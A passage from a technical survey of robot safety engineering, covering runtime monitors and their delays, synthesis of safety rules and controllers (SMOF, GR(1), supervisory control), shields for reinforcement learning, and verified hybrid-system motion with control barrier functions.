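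They then studied *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They proved that edit automata can enforce safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

Suppose that no mission may end with the drill in the ground. A run that ends right after *start drill* is unacceptable, but one that continues with *retract drill* is acceptable. When the program requests *start drill*, a monitor that can only halt it must either do so, which rules out acceptable missions, or let it continue, which risks the program ending before it retracts the drill. A monitor that can insert actions lets the drilling start and, if the program tries to shut down before retracting the drill, inserts *retract drill* first.

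This theory treats a run as a list of actions, which suits software better than robots. An edit automaton can hold back a doubtful action and release it once the run is certain to be acceptable. But if a robot's monitor held back *take picture* until the program asked to send the picture, the program would wait for a picture that did not exist. Actions the monitor inserts can also fail on a robot. For example, *retract drill* fails if the robot has no battery power or the drill is jammed.

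### When the robot keeps moving

After a monitor blocks a command, the robot may still be moving, airborne or holding something. Stopping the wheels is usually safe for a rover on level ground, so its monitor can do that by default. A drone falls if its motors stop in flight, so its monitor has to insert an action such as hovering or landing, which requires battery power and often a valid position estimate. Engineers can compute suitable interventions from a specification or have the monitor switch to a simpler fallback controller.

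Stopping can cause problems even where it is safe. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* describes a humanoid robot on the International Space Station that could not distinguish between faults in its knee joints, such as a drifting sensor and a violated assumption about its surroundings. It responded by freezing in place, and it took up room in a confined space until a ground controller found the cause and it could move again. The researchers used run-time monitoring to tell the faults apart on board by how their signals develop over time.

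### Acting before the violation

Because a robot takes time to stop, a monitor that waits for a violation is too late to prevent it. Take the rule that the rover must stay at least 0.5 m from any boulder. Let v be its speed, a its braking deceleration and τ the total delay before the brakes take effect. During the delay, the rover travels vτ. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). If the distance sensor can be wrong by e, the monitor must order a stop as soon as the measured distance falls to

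0.5 + e + vτ + v²/(2a)

Suppose the rover drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². The delay τ could consist of:

- up to 0.10 s until the next sensor reading
- 0.10 s for the sensor to process and deliver it
- 0.01 s for the monitor to evaluate it
- 0.09 s for the stop command to reach the brakes and take effect

The total delay before braking is 0.3 s. With a sensor error of 0.2 m and a rover speed of 1 m/s, the monitor must act at 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.5 m, three times the distance in the rule. At 2 m/s it must act at 3.3 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If a person walks towards the slower rover at 1.5 m/s, they cover 1.95 m in the 1.3 s it needs to stop, so the threshold rises to 3.45 m.

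A larger threshold makes the monitor less permissive, since the rover will also stop for boulders it would have steered around. A faster monitor would hardly help, because its 0.01 s accounts for only one centimetre, compared with half a metre for braking.

The same reasoning applies to the deadline rule. If the drill slips, the rover must stop within two seconds, so τ + v/a ≤ 2. With the figures above, this holds for speeds up to 1.7 m/s. The monitor can enforce the rule by rejecting any command to drive faster than that, though it cannot prevent the slip or strengthen the brakes.

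### Monitors for ROS

In the Robot Operating System (ROS), programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels, or *topics*, and call each other's *services*, which return a response. ROSMonitoring inserts a monitor node between the others. The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the *oracle*, which evaluates the formula and returns a verdict. The monitor logs any violation and, in filter mode, also withholds the offending message. Version 2.0 added monitoring of services, checking both the request and the response.

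Messages on different topics may not arrive in the order the nodes sent them. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested their monitor on the battery system of a firefighting drone. Status messages often arrived before the battery readings they were based on, causing frequent wrong verdicts in every run. Version 2.0 can restore the order by storing messages until every monitored channel has at least one waiting, then releasing the oldest. All verdicts were then correct, but early messages had to wait for a service that the software rarely called. The battery sent 25 readings per second, and the second call came at about the sixtieth reading, so the first readings must have waited for more than two seconds, during which a rover moving at 1 m/s would travel over two metres.

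Reordering can also cause a deadlock. This happens when the monitor holds a message until a second one arrives, but the node that sends the second message needs the first before it can send. The researchers had to restructure their example to avoid this.

A drive to a distant point takes too long for a simple request and response, so ROS 2 handles it as an *action*. A client sends a goal, and the server accepts or rejects it. If the server accepts, it sends feedback until it returns the result. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, point out that a monitor that withholds the feedback hides it from the client but does not stop the robot. They extended ROSMonitoring to track each goal. Their monitor can reject a goal before it reaches the server, and it sends a cancellation if the server has already accepted the goal.

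They tried this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm and a gripper. The navigation software does not check whether the arm is folded, and the arm software does not check whether the robot is driving. The monitor applied three rules across both:

- G(navrequest → (armstowed ∨ armcarry)): a drive may start only with the arm in one of two compact positions.
- G(armrequest → ¬navactive): no new arm movement may start during a drive.
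- G(gripperopenrequest → ¬navactive): the gripper may not start to open during a drive.

Without the monitor, the robot moved its arm while driving in one scenario and dropped the box it was carrying in another. The monitor prevented both without stopping the drive.

The rules can still let the robot drive while its arm is extending. If a request to drive arrives after a request to extend the arm but before the arm has visibly moved, both requests pass, because no drive is active at the first request and the arm is still folded at the second. This is another fault in which something changes after the check, and the two scenarios did not include it. A fourth rule, G(navrequest → ¬armactive), would prevent it.

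### What monitoring costs

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also measured the delay that monitoring adds, using very short actions that compute Fibonacci numbers. The median slowdown over 7,600 settings was 6.5-fold. For repeated calls between one client and one server, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. In the largest setting, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it, or about 20 milliseconds more per action.

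These ratios look worse than they would on a robot, because each unmonitored action took only about two milliseconds. Adding 20 milliseconds to a ten-second drive would lengthen it by 0.2%. However, the delay grows with the number and size of messages, and a long drive can produce a lot of feedback. The benchmark used an oracle that approved everything without evaluating a formula. It also ran one action at a time, so it did not measure how long simultaneous actions would wait for the single connection they share.

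RoboSC, another tool for ROS, generates controllers that enforce requirements. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboSC lengthens the average control cycle by about 957%, or 33.5 microseconds. A rover travelling at 1 m/s moves about 0.03 millimetres in that time. For safety, the absolute delay matters more than the percentage, as long as the processor can keep up.

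Luckcuck and colleagues generate monitors from contracts, which state what each node may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. They applied their tool, VANDA, to a rover that inspects a nuclear store. Engineers can verify each node separately, by proof or by testing, and the monitors then check during operation that the contracts hold.

### Copilot, Ogma and R2U2

On an aircraft or spacecraft, a monitor must also run within a fixed amount of memory and must not crash. Copilot, a language used at NASA, describes a monitor as operations on *streams*, sequences with one value per time step. For the drill rule, one line is enough:

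`trigger "stopwheels" (moving && down) []`

Copilot compiles this to C code that evaluates the condition at every step and calls `stopwheels`, a function the engineers write, whenever the condition is true. The generated code contains no loops or recursion and stores only as much history as the formula needs.

Ogma connects FRET to Copilot by turning FRETISH requirements into Copilot monitors. In *Monitoring ROS2*, these monitors run as part of a ROS 2 system. They detect and report violations but do not block messages.

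An error in the Copilot compiler could make the C code it generates differ from the monitor's specification. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that checks the compiler's output for each monitor. It proves that the specification and the C code start in matching states and that every step preserves the match, so both call the same functions with the same values. The tool took just under a year to build and exposed several compiler bugs, including memory errors and a sign function that returned 1 for zero.

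NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof showed that the code matched the specification, but the team relied on randomised tests and measurements for the limits on running time and memory.

R2U2 has run on Robonaut2, several NASA drones, a sounding rocket and a small satellite, and in the vehicle management system for NASA's planned Lunar Gateway station. These deployments show that it fits on flight hardware, but they don't measure how many faults it would miss. Aurandt and colleagues warn that its usefulness depends heavily on correct configuration. Their 2025 web tool lets engineers step forwards and backwards through a recorded trace and see when R2U2 reaches each verdict, so they can find a wrong formula before the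 flight.

### What must be trusted

Security engineers have had a standard for monitors that enforce rules since 1972. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists its three conditions: the monitor must gain control at every relevant event, be able to block a violation, and be tamper-proof.

On a robot, the first condition means that no command may reach the motors without passing through the monitor. ROSMonitoring redirects the channels of the nodes listed in its configuration file. If somebody later adds a node without listing it, that node may be able to send its goals straight to the server. A monitor placed directly in front of the motor controller is harder to bypass, but it receives wheel speeds instead of goals such as "drive to the rock", so rules about the mission are harder to state there.

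Tampering can be accidental. The C code that Copilot generates becomes part of a larger program, and a memory error elsewhere in that program could overwrite the monitor's stored values. Scott and colleagues' proof also assumes that the functions the monitor calls, such as `stopwheels`, do not change its memory. Running the monitor on a separate processor gives better protection.

An enforcing monitor can become a hazard. In filter mode, ROSMonitoring waits for the oracle's verdict before it forwards a command, so a crashed oracle could hold up every command, including a cancellation. The monitor also blocks any cancellation that violates the formula, so a badly written formula could keep the robot moving. A rover's stop command should therefore have its own route to the brakes that does not depend on any verdict, while a drone needs such a route to a safe landing instead.

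A monitor that reads the same drill switch as the executive gives no protection if that switch sticks. With a second sensor, such as one that measures the drill's position, the monitor can detect when the two readings disagree. The monitor may not be able to identify which reading is wrong, and then the rover has to wait, as Robonaut2 did, until somebody finds the cause.

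## Computing safety rules and controllers from a specification

A monitor that can brake a robot or lock its arm needs rules for when to do so. Engineers often write these rules case by case and can easily miss a case. Synthesis can compute the rules instead.

### SMOF: rules for a monitor

SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from LAAS, produces rules for a monitor that runs separately from the robot's main software. Engineers begin with a guide-word hazard analysis and turn each hazard that the monitor can observe into an invariant. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, use the example of a factory robot with an arm on a mobile platform, where the arm must be folded whenever the platform exceeds a certain speed.

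The model has three speeds (low, just below the limit, and above it) and two arm positions, which gives six states. Driving above the limit with the arm out is the catastrophic state. The speed can change by only one level per step, but the arm can fold or unfold in that same step. A *warning state* is a state from which one step can lead to the catastrophic state, and this model has three.

The monitor has two interventions. Braking stops the speed from rising to the next level, but only if it begins as soon as the speed leaves the low level. After that, too little of the margin may be left. Locking keeps a folded arm folded and has no effect on an arm that is already out. SMOF assigns the interventions like this:

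| Speed | Arm folded | Arm out |
|---|---|---|
| Low | safe | safe |
| Just below the limit | warning: lock the arm | warning: brake |
| Above the limit | warning: lock the arm | catastrophic |

Each warning state could receive neither intervention, either one, or both, so there are 4³ = 64 candidate sets of rules. SMOF arranges them as a tree with one warning state per level and searches it by *branch and bound*, which abandons a branch once no choice further down could succeed. According to LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, SMOF calls the model checker NuSMV both to decide which branches to cut and to confirm a solution. In this example:

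- Just below the limit with the arm out, the monitor must brake, because locking has no effect. This removes half of the candidates.
- Just below the limit with the arm folded, doing nothing is unsafe, because the speed could rise and the arm unfold in the same step. Braking would be safe, but the platform could then never exceed the limit, even with its arm folded. The monitor must therefore lock the arm and leave the brakes off.
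- Above the limit, only locking the arm prevents the catastrophe.

Four candidates remain, and they differ only in interventions that have no effect. The rules also support each other. Because the arm stays locked at higher speeds, the robot can enter the braking state only from low speed, when braking works.

### Ruling out the robot that never moves

The search rejected braking with the arm folded because of a permissiveness requirement. Without one, "always brake" would be a perfectly good answer. By default, SMOF requires for every non-catastrophic state s that

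AG EF s

This is a formula of *computation tree logic* (CTL), whose formulas can refer to alternative futures. AG means "in every reachable state" and EF means "some continuation leads to", so the formula requires that the robot can always get back to s. LTL cannot express this, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace.

The weaker requirement EF s is only that s be reachable from the initial state, so it permits an emergency stop from which the robot cannot recover by itself.

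The default requirement is often too strict. If the factory robot never needs to exceed the limit, brakes alone are enough, but SMOF would reject that solution. Engineers can instead list the states that the robot's tasks require. LAAS reports that this is very useful in practice, because the default is often why SMOF finds no solution.

### A robot on the runway

LAAS applied SMOF to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights. LAAS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* describes a sensor on the robot's side that passes 15 to 20 cm above the lights at up to 1.4 m/s. The robot works at night, and its operator at the end of the runway cannot see it. The hazard analysis covered 1,623 possible deviations from normal operation and identified ten hazards, four of which a monitor could address.

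One hazard was a robot stuck on the runway during an emergency landing. The team originally planned for the robot to drive itself off, but that would have required certifying its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. They decided to have the operator fetch it instead, which only requires knowing where it is. The monitor therefore stops the robot as soon as it loses communication.

For the rule against entering prohibited zones, the only intervention was a full stop. SMOF found no solution under its default requirement, because a robot that has stopped at the edge of a zone can't drive away. The team accepted a weaker requirement, so a person has to move the robot after it stops there.

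Collisions were harder to handle because the robot does its normal work in warning states, passing within centimetres of the lights. A monitor that stopped it near every obstacle would prevent it from measuring anything. Its two laser scanners also could not distinguish a light, which fits under the sensor arm, from a person, who does not. The team added a third scanner and a new intervention that prevents the robot from steering any closer to the lights. With these additions, SMOF computed a solution that stops the robot for tall obstacles and restricts its steering for low ones.

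That model had one obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model, with several obstacles spread over five zones, had 94 warning states, which allow 4⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶, combinations of the two interventions. A thorough search was too slow, and a faster search that can miss solutions found none. The team therefore adapted the simple model's rules by hand, and NuSMV could still confirm that the adapted rules were safe and permissive.

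SMOF treats each invariant separately, so its last step is to check that the rules never trigger incompatible interventions, such as braking and accelerating, at the same time. The four sets of rules for the runway robot passed this check. They assume that low obstacles stay still, an assumption that would fail for a moving animal such as a hare.

*Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* presents the study as an example of how safety affects a robot's development. Failed attempts at synthesis led to both the extra scanner and the steering restriction. LAAS has also applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

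### Synthesis as a game

*Reactive synthesis* treats the robot's controller and the environment as opponents in a game. The environment chooses the inputs, such as sensor events, and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller must satisfy its specification for every sequence of inputs that the assumptions about the environment allow.

Suppose a rover works on a slope above a cliff, between 1 and 5 metres from the edge. A rock wall at 5 metres stops it from going further up. In each turn, the rover drives one metre uphill, stays still or drives one metre downhill. The ground may then slide and carry it towards the edge, by up to 2 metres if it began the turn within 2 metres of the edge, and by up to 1 metre otherwise.

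Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve such a game backwards. The algorithm starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the robot does, the environment can force it into the set. It stops when there is nothing left to add:

1. At 1 metre, the rover can drive up to 2 metres and slide 2 metres back, over the edge. Its other moves are worse, so this position is dangerous.
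2. At 2 metres, it can drive up to 3 and slide back to 1, which is dangerous. So 2 metres is dangerous too.
3. At 3 metres, it can drive up to 4 and slide back to 3 at worst. The algorithm adds nothing and stops.

The remaining positions, from 3 to 5 metres, form the *winning region*, the states from which the rover can stay safe forever. At 3 metres the rover must drive uphill, at 4 it may also stay where it is, and at 5 it may do anything. An executive that checks only the next state would let it drive downhill from 4 metres, since no single slide from there reaches the edge. It could then reach 2 metres, where no later choice can guarantee its safety.

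### Why GR(1) is tractable

A controller for an arbitrary LTL formula can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length 10, 2 to the power 2¹⁰ is already about 10³⁰⁸. Researchers therefore often use a fragment called *Generalized Reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1). Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write its formulas in the form

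(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ GF J₂ᵉ ∧ …) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ GF J₂ˢ ∧ …)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side contains the guarantees of the system (s). Each side has an initial condition θ, a rule ρ that relates one state to the next, and goals J that must hold infinitely often (GF).

For the rover, ρᵉ limits how far the ground can slide, and ρˢ forbids going over the edge. If the rover must also keep returning to a charger at 5 metres, the goal is GF charging. This goal is impossible under the present assumptions, because the ground could slide by a metre every turn and keep the rover at 3 metres forever. Adding the assumption GF noslide, that there are infinitely many turns in which the ground does not slide, makes the goal achievable.

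Because ρ concerns only one step and each J only one state, an algorithm can work directly on the states, with nested versions of the backward computation above. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with every yes-or-no variable. Tools reduce this state explosion by storing whole sets of states compactly, but it remains a problem. According to *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017), the fragment covers most of the well-known specification patterns.

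*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a case study, using a toy-scale robot, on what software engineers would need in order to use GR(1) tools. Its specifications could include ready-made patterns, and when no controller could satisfy a specification, the tools computed a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force any controller to violate the specification.

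### Supervisory control

A synthesised controller chooses the robot's actions, but a robot with a planner may need only a list of prohibitions. *Supervisory control*, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s, computes such a list. It models the robot as a *plant* with controllable events, such as *start drive*, and uncontrollable ones, such as faults. A *supervisor* may disable only controllable events. As *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains, it should be safe, *nonblocking* (able to finish its task from every state it reaches) and *maximally permissive* (forbidding nothing unnecessarily).

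With the four events used so far for wheels and drill, the result is the familiar pair of hand-written rules that keep driving and drilling apart. Now suppose that a latch holds the drill up and the rover has to release it before drilling. An unlatched drill can drop by itself, which is an uncontrollable event. There are six states:

| | Latched | Unlatched | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | allowed | allowed | allowed |
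| Moving | allowed | removed by the algorithm | forbidden by the requirement |

The supervisor cannot stop the drill from dropping, so the algorithm removes the state in which the rover moves with its drill unlatched. To keep the rover out of that state, the algorithm disables *start drive* while the drill is unlatched and *unlatch* while the rover moves. Someone who wrote rules only about driving and lowering the drill would miss both restrictions. In this example the algorithm stops after removing one state, but in general it keeps removing states that block the task or from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, until none are left.

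*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) gives a robot navigation example of the same kind. An uncontrollable move leads from one state into danger, so the supervisor has to keep the robot out of that state.

Supervisors usually leave the planner more choice than controllers from reactive synthesis do. In a robot example in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021), a translation into reactive synthesis gave a controller that enables at most one controllable event in each state, whereas the supervisor allowed more of the acceptable behaviour. However, a supervisor can only forbid events, so ordering the robot to brake requires an intervention like SMOF's.

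### Shields for learning robots

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The agent may take harmful actions while experimenting, and it learns from a penalty only after the harm is done. A *shield* uses a winning region computed in advance to restrict the agent to safe actions during and after training. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the slope example, a pre-shield would allow only "uphill" at 3 metres.

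Researchers developed shields for reactive systems in general and first combined them with reinforcement learning in 2018. Early applications were mostly computer games. More recent ones include robots and driving, and Könighofer and colleagues call these first steps towards real-world use.

In one simulation, a delivery drone must avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, partly because it did not have to learn collision avoidance.

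Absolute safety can be too strict a requirement, for example if any gust could blow the drone into a wall. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could afterwards keep the risk of an accident within h steps at or below a threshold ε. In a second simulation, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 than with no shield or with ε = 0. Without a shield, it settled on a short, narrow path close to the buildings, and with ε = 0 it took a long detour.

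The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, in each of which the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. With ε = 0.1, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always play safe from then on. An agent that takes the risk in all four steps meets disaster with probability

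1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented a shield without this gap. They proved that every policy their shield allows keeps to the overall threshold, and that the shield allows every safe policy. The probabilities in the model can be ranges instead of exact values, and the proof covers the worst case within those ranges. In their experiments, they estimated the ranges from samples, and the agent earned more reward with more samples.

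Practical tools have lagged behind the theory. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say that shielding has few applications because shields are hard to connect to standard learning software and the models are hard to build. Their tool, TempestPy, makes shields easier to connect to that software. Their library, MiniGridSafe, generates models automatically, but only for its own grid worlds. In one of these, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. An unshielded agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents fell in only a few times. TempestPy has to list every state of its model, so it still works only for small state spaces.

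Robots also have continuous positions and speeds. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) checks in advance that its shield can find a safe action in every state, and tests the shield on a navigation problem. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL tasks, such as regular recharging, during learning. It does this using barrier functions, which keep continuous motion within safe limits. Its results come from simulations.

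Large shields are hard for people to inspect, and so are SMOF's rules once there are more than a few warning states. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses decision trees to explain why a shield allows or blocks an action. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

### When an assumption is false

These guarantees depend on the model. Suppose rain can make the ground slide by 2 metres anywhere on the slope. A rover at 3 metres that follows its controller and drives uphill can then slide back to 2 metres, and later over the edge.

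Georgescu and colleagues study such failures using the example of a mine pump. The pump must run after the water gets high and must be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be on and off at once, and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

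Their system monitors the assumptions while the agent runs. When an assumption fails, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumption to fit what happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether a controller can still meet the guarantees. If not, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well. For the mine, the new specification requires pumping only when there is no methane.

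The researchers trained each controller while the assumption held and then tested it with the assumption broken. Success means satisfying the repaired specification, and less negative rewards are better:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed, from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
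| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield restored compliance and lost almost no reward, but it complied with a weaker specification, which allows the mine to flood while methane is present. That is probably the right choice here, but in general a specification does not record which of two guarantees matters more, so engineers should decide in advance which ones a program may weaken. Pausing to wait for a new shield is also a problem for robots that cannot safely stop, such as a drone in flight.

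A controller can satisfy its specification by causing an assumption to fail, because a GR(1) formula is an implication and holds whenever its left side is false. For example, if a delivery robot's specification assumes that a doorway will be clear infinitely often, the robot can satisfy the formula by staying parked in the doorway and making no deliveries.

### When no controller exists

A specification that no controller can satisfy is *unrealisable*. If the engineer corrects the rover's model so that the ground can slide by 2 metres anywhere, the backward computation eventually adds every position on the slope, so the winning region is empty. The engineer then knows before the mission that better programming will not help.

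When no controller can meet the specification, engineers need more information to decide what to change. A counter-strategy shows how the environment can force a violation, in the rover example by sliding the rover 2 metres in every turn. Tools can also compute an *unrealisable core*, a minimal set of requirements that cannot all hold. With SMOF, engineers can remove the permissiveness requirement and search for safety rules again. If the search now finds rules, the requirement was too strict or the interventions restrict the robot too much. If it still finds none, the monitor lacks the means to keep the robot safe.

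The latter happened with the factory robot, which carries open boxes that it must not tilt too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The team considered allowing tilted boxes inside the storage area, where parts would not fall far. It also found that it could keep the original rule by giving the monitor a way to lock the gripper.

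Some tools find such changes automatically. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022) describes a method that proposes new robot skills or changes to existing ones, such as letting a skill start in more situations or removing some of its possible outcomes. For the rover in the rain, a skill that drives 2 metres uphill per turn would be enough, because the rover could then always make up for a slide. But its motors might be too weak for that. To avoid such proposals, the method in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) takes a list of physically impossible transitions as input and searches for skills that the robot can carry out.

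## Proving and enforcing safe motion

An executive can record whether a drill is retracted as a yes or a no, but it needs more than that to determine whether a moving rover can still stop. A rover that brakes at 1 m/s² and is two metres from a boulder can stop easily from 1 m/s, but from 2 m/s it stops only as it reaches the boulder. Rules that check only whether the rover is *moving* and the drill is *down* treat both cases the same way.

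The monitor's braking threshold, 0.5 + e + vτ + v²/(2a), depends on speed, but it assumes that the rover drives straight and holds its speed until the brakes take effect. A real controller might accelerate in that interval or turn towards a different boulder. Ruling out a collision requires a proof that the threshold is sufficient for every decision the controller may make and for all the motion between decisions.

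### Decisions and differential equations

A *hybrid system* is a model that combines discrete decisions with differential equations for the motion that follows each decision. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write such models as short programs. The one for a robot among moving obstacles has the form

(obstacle ; robot ; motion)*

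The semicolon means "then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". In each round:

1. The obstacle picks any direction and any speed up to a limit V.
2. The robot picks one of three options. It may always brake fully. If it has stopped, it may stay where it is. If a certain distance condition holds, it may choose a new curve and accelerate.
3. Both move for at most ε seconds. The robot's position p and speed v follow p′ = v·n and v′ = a, where the prime marks a rate of change, n is the direction the robot faces and a is the acceleration it chose. The speed can't fall below zero, since braking does not push a robot backwards.

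The claim to prove is

start → [(obstacle ; robot ; motion)*] safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". A run may end at any instant of a motion, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

The model does not specify how the robot chooses among the permitted curves, so the proof applies to any algorithm that respects the distance condition. One such algorithm is the *dynamic window* algorithm, which discards unsafe speeds and curves and then picks the best of the rest.

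### Passive safety

No robot can promise that nothing will ever hit it, because a person can walk into a parked robot. The researchers therefore proved *passive safety*, which requires only that the robot never be moving when it touches an obstacle:

v ≠ 0 → ‖pᵣ − pₒ‖ > 0

The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if

‖pᵣ − pₒ‖∞ > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

The symbols are:

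- pᵣ and pₒ: the positions of the robot and of the nearest point of the obstacle
- ‖ ‖∞: the larger of the two coordinate differences, which is simpler to reason about than the straight-line distance
- v: the robot's current speed
- V: the highest speed an obstacle can reach
- A: the robot's maximum acceleration
- b: the deceleration its brakes can always achieve
- ε: the longest time before a new decision takes effect, including sensor and motor delays

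Suppose the robot drives at 1 m/s, people walk at up to 1 m/s, A and b are both 1 m/s², and ε is 0.05 s. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for 0.05 s, covers about 0.05 m and reaches 1.05 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 0.55 m and 1.05 s. A person walking towards it covers 1.10 m in the total of 1.10 s. The sum is 1.70 m, as the condition gives. (The paper's own table of example distances lists 0.61 m for these values, but that is the figure for stationary obstacles.)

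The proof is an induction, like the one for the drill rule, but with an invariant that contains numbers. While the robot moves, it must satisfy

‖pᵣ − pₒ‖ > v²/(2b) + V·v/b

so that it can still brake in time even if the obstacle heads straight for it. When the robot brakes, the right side shrinks at a rate of v + V. The distance cannot shrink faster than that, so the invariant survives. When the robot is stopped, there is nothing to show. When it accelerates, the distance condition has reserved enough room for ε seconds of acceleration, after which the invariant still holds. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, while the researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic.

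Because the proof keeps A, b, V and ε as symbols, it holds for every robot whose values satisfy the assumptions. Engineers can use the condition to find a speed limit. With these values and 0.25 m of clearance at a door, the limit is 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but only 0.12 m/s if people may walk at 1 m/s. Using the larger coordinate difference also makes the condition more restrictive, since an obstacle diagonally ahead must be up to 41% further away than the formula's distance.

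A passively safe robot can still cause accidents by stopping where others can't avoid it, for instance just around a corner. *Passive friendly safety* adds V²/(2bₒ) + τV to the required distance, where V is the obstacle's speed, bₒ its braking power and τ its reaction time. For a person walking at 1 m/s who needs half a second to react and then slows at 1 m/s², this adds a metre.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can make progress. It can reach a waypoint on a free path, and it can cross an intersection if the other vehicle keeps moving and does not block the crossing forever.

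### From the proof to a run-time check

The proof does not cover a robot whose brakes are weaker than b. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for detecting such differences between the robot and the model during operation.

Checking the invariant at run time would be too late, because once it is false, braking no longer guarantees safety. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain what the robot does. It starts from the formula

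⟨model⟩ (x = x⁺)

which means that at least one run of the model leads from the previous readings x to the current readings x⁺. Evaluating this directly would require solving differential equations on the robot. A theorem prover does that work beforehand and reduces the formula to comparisons between numbers, with a proof that passing these comparisons implies the original formula.

The result is three monitors:

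- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the motors. Suppose a person is 1.6 m away, both speeds are 1 m/s, and the navigation software wants to accelerate. The condition requires 1.70 m, so the monitor replaces the command with braking. This is still in time, because the invariant requires only 1.5 m.
- The *model monitor* compares successive readings. If a person moves at 1.5 m/s when V is 1 m/s, or the robot slows down less than its brakes should allow, the proof no longer covers the situation and the robot starts a fail-safe action.
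- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would remain safe until the next decision if the motion deviated from the model by up to a given amount.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. No monitor could guarantee safety if the real motion could differ from the model without limit between two readings, so the prediction monitor's guarantee depends on the bound on that difference.

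A model without tolerance would cause constant false alarms, since real measurements never match predictions exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include expected sensor errors and disturbances in the model before deriving the monitors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to robots whose sensors do not reveal the true state.

The code that runs these checks could also contain errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the guarantee from the hybrid model to the executable program, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. They did not prove that the physical surroundings match the model, so the monitors check this as the robot runs.

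### The smallest safe correction

Replacing a command with full braking is abrupt, and often a smaller change would do. A *control barrier function* makes it possible to calculate that change. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider robots whose state x changes according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. In every state, there must be a possible command that satisfies

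h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ. The safety margin h may then shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition, it stays safe.

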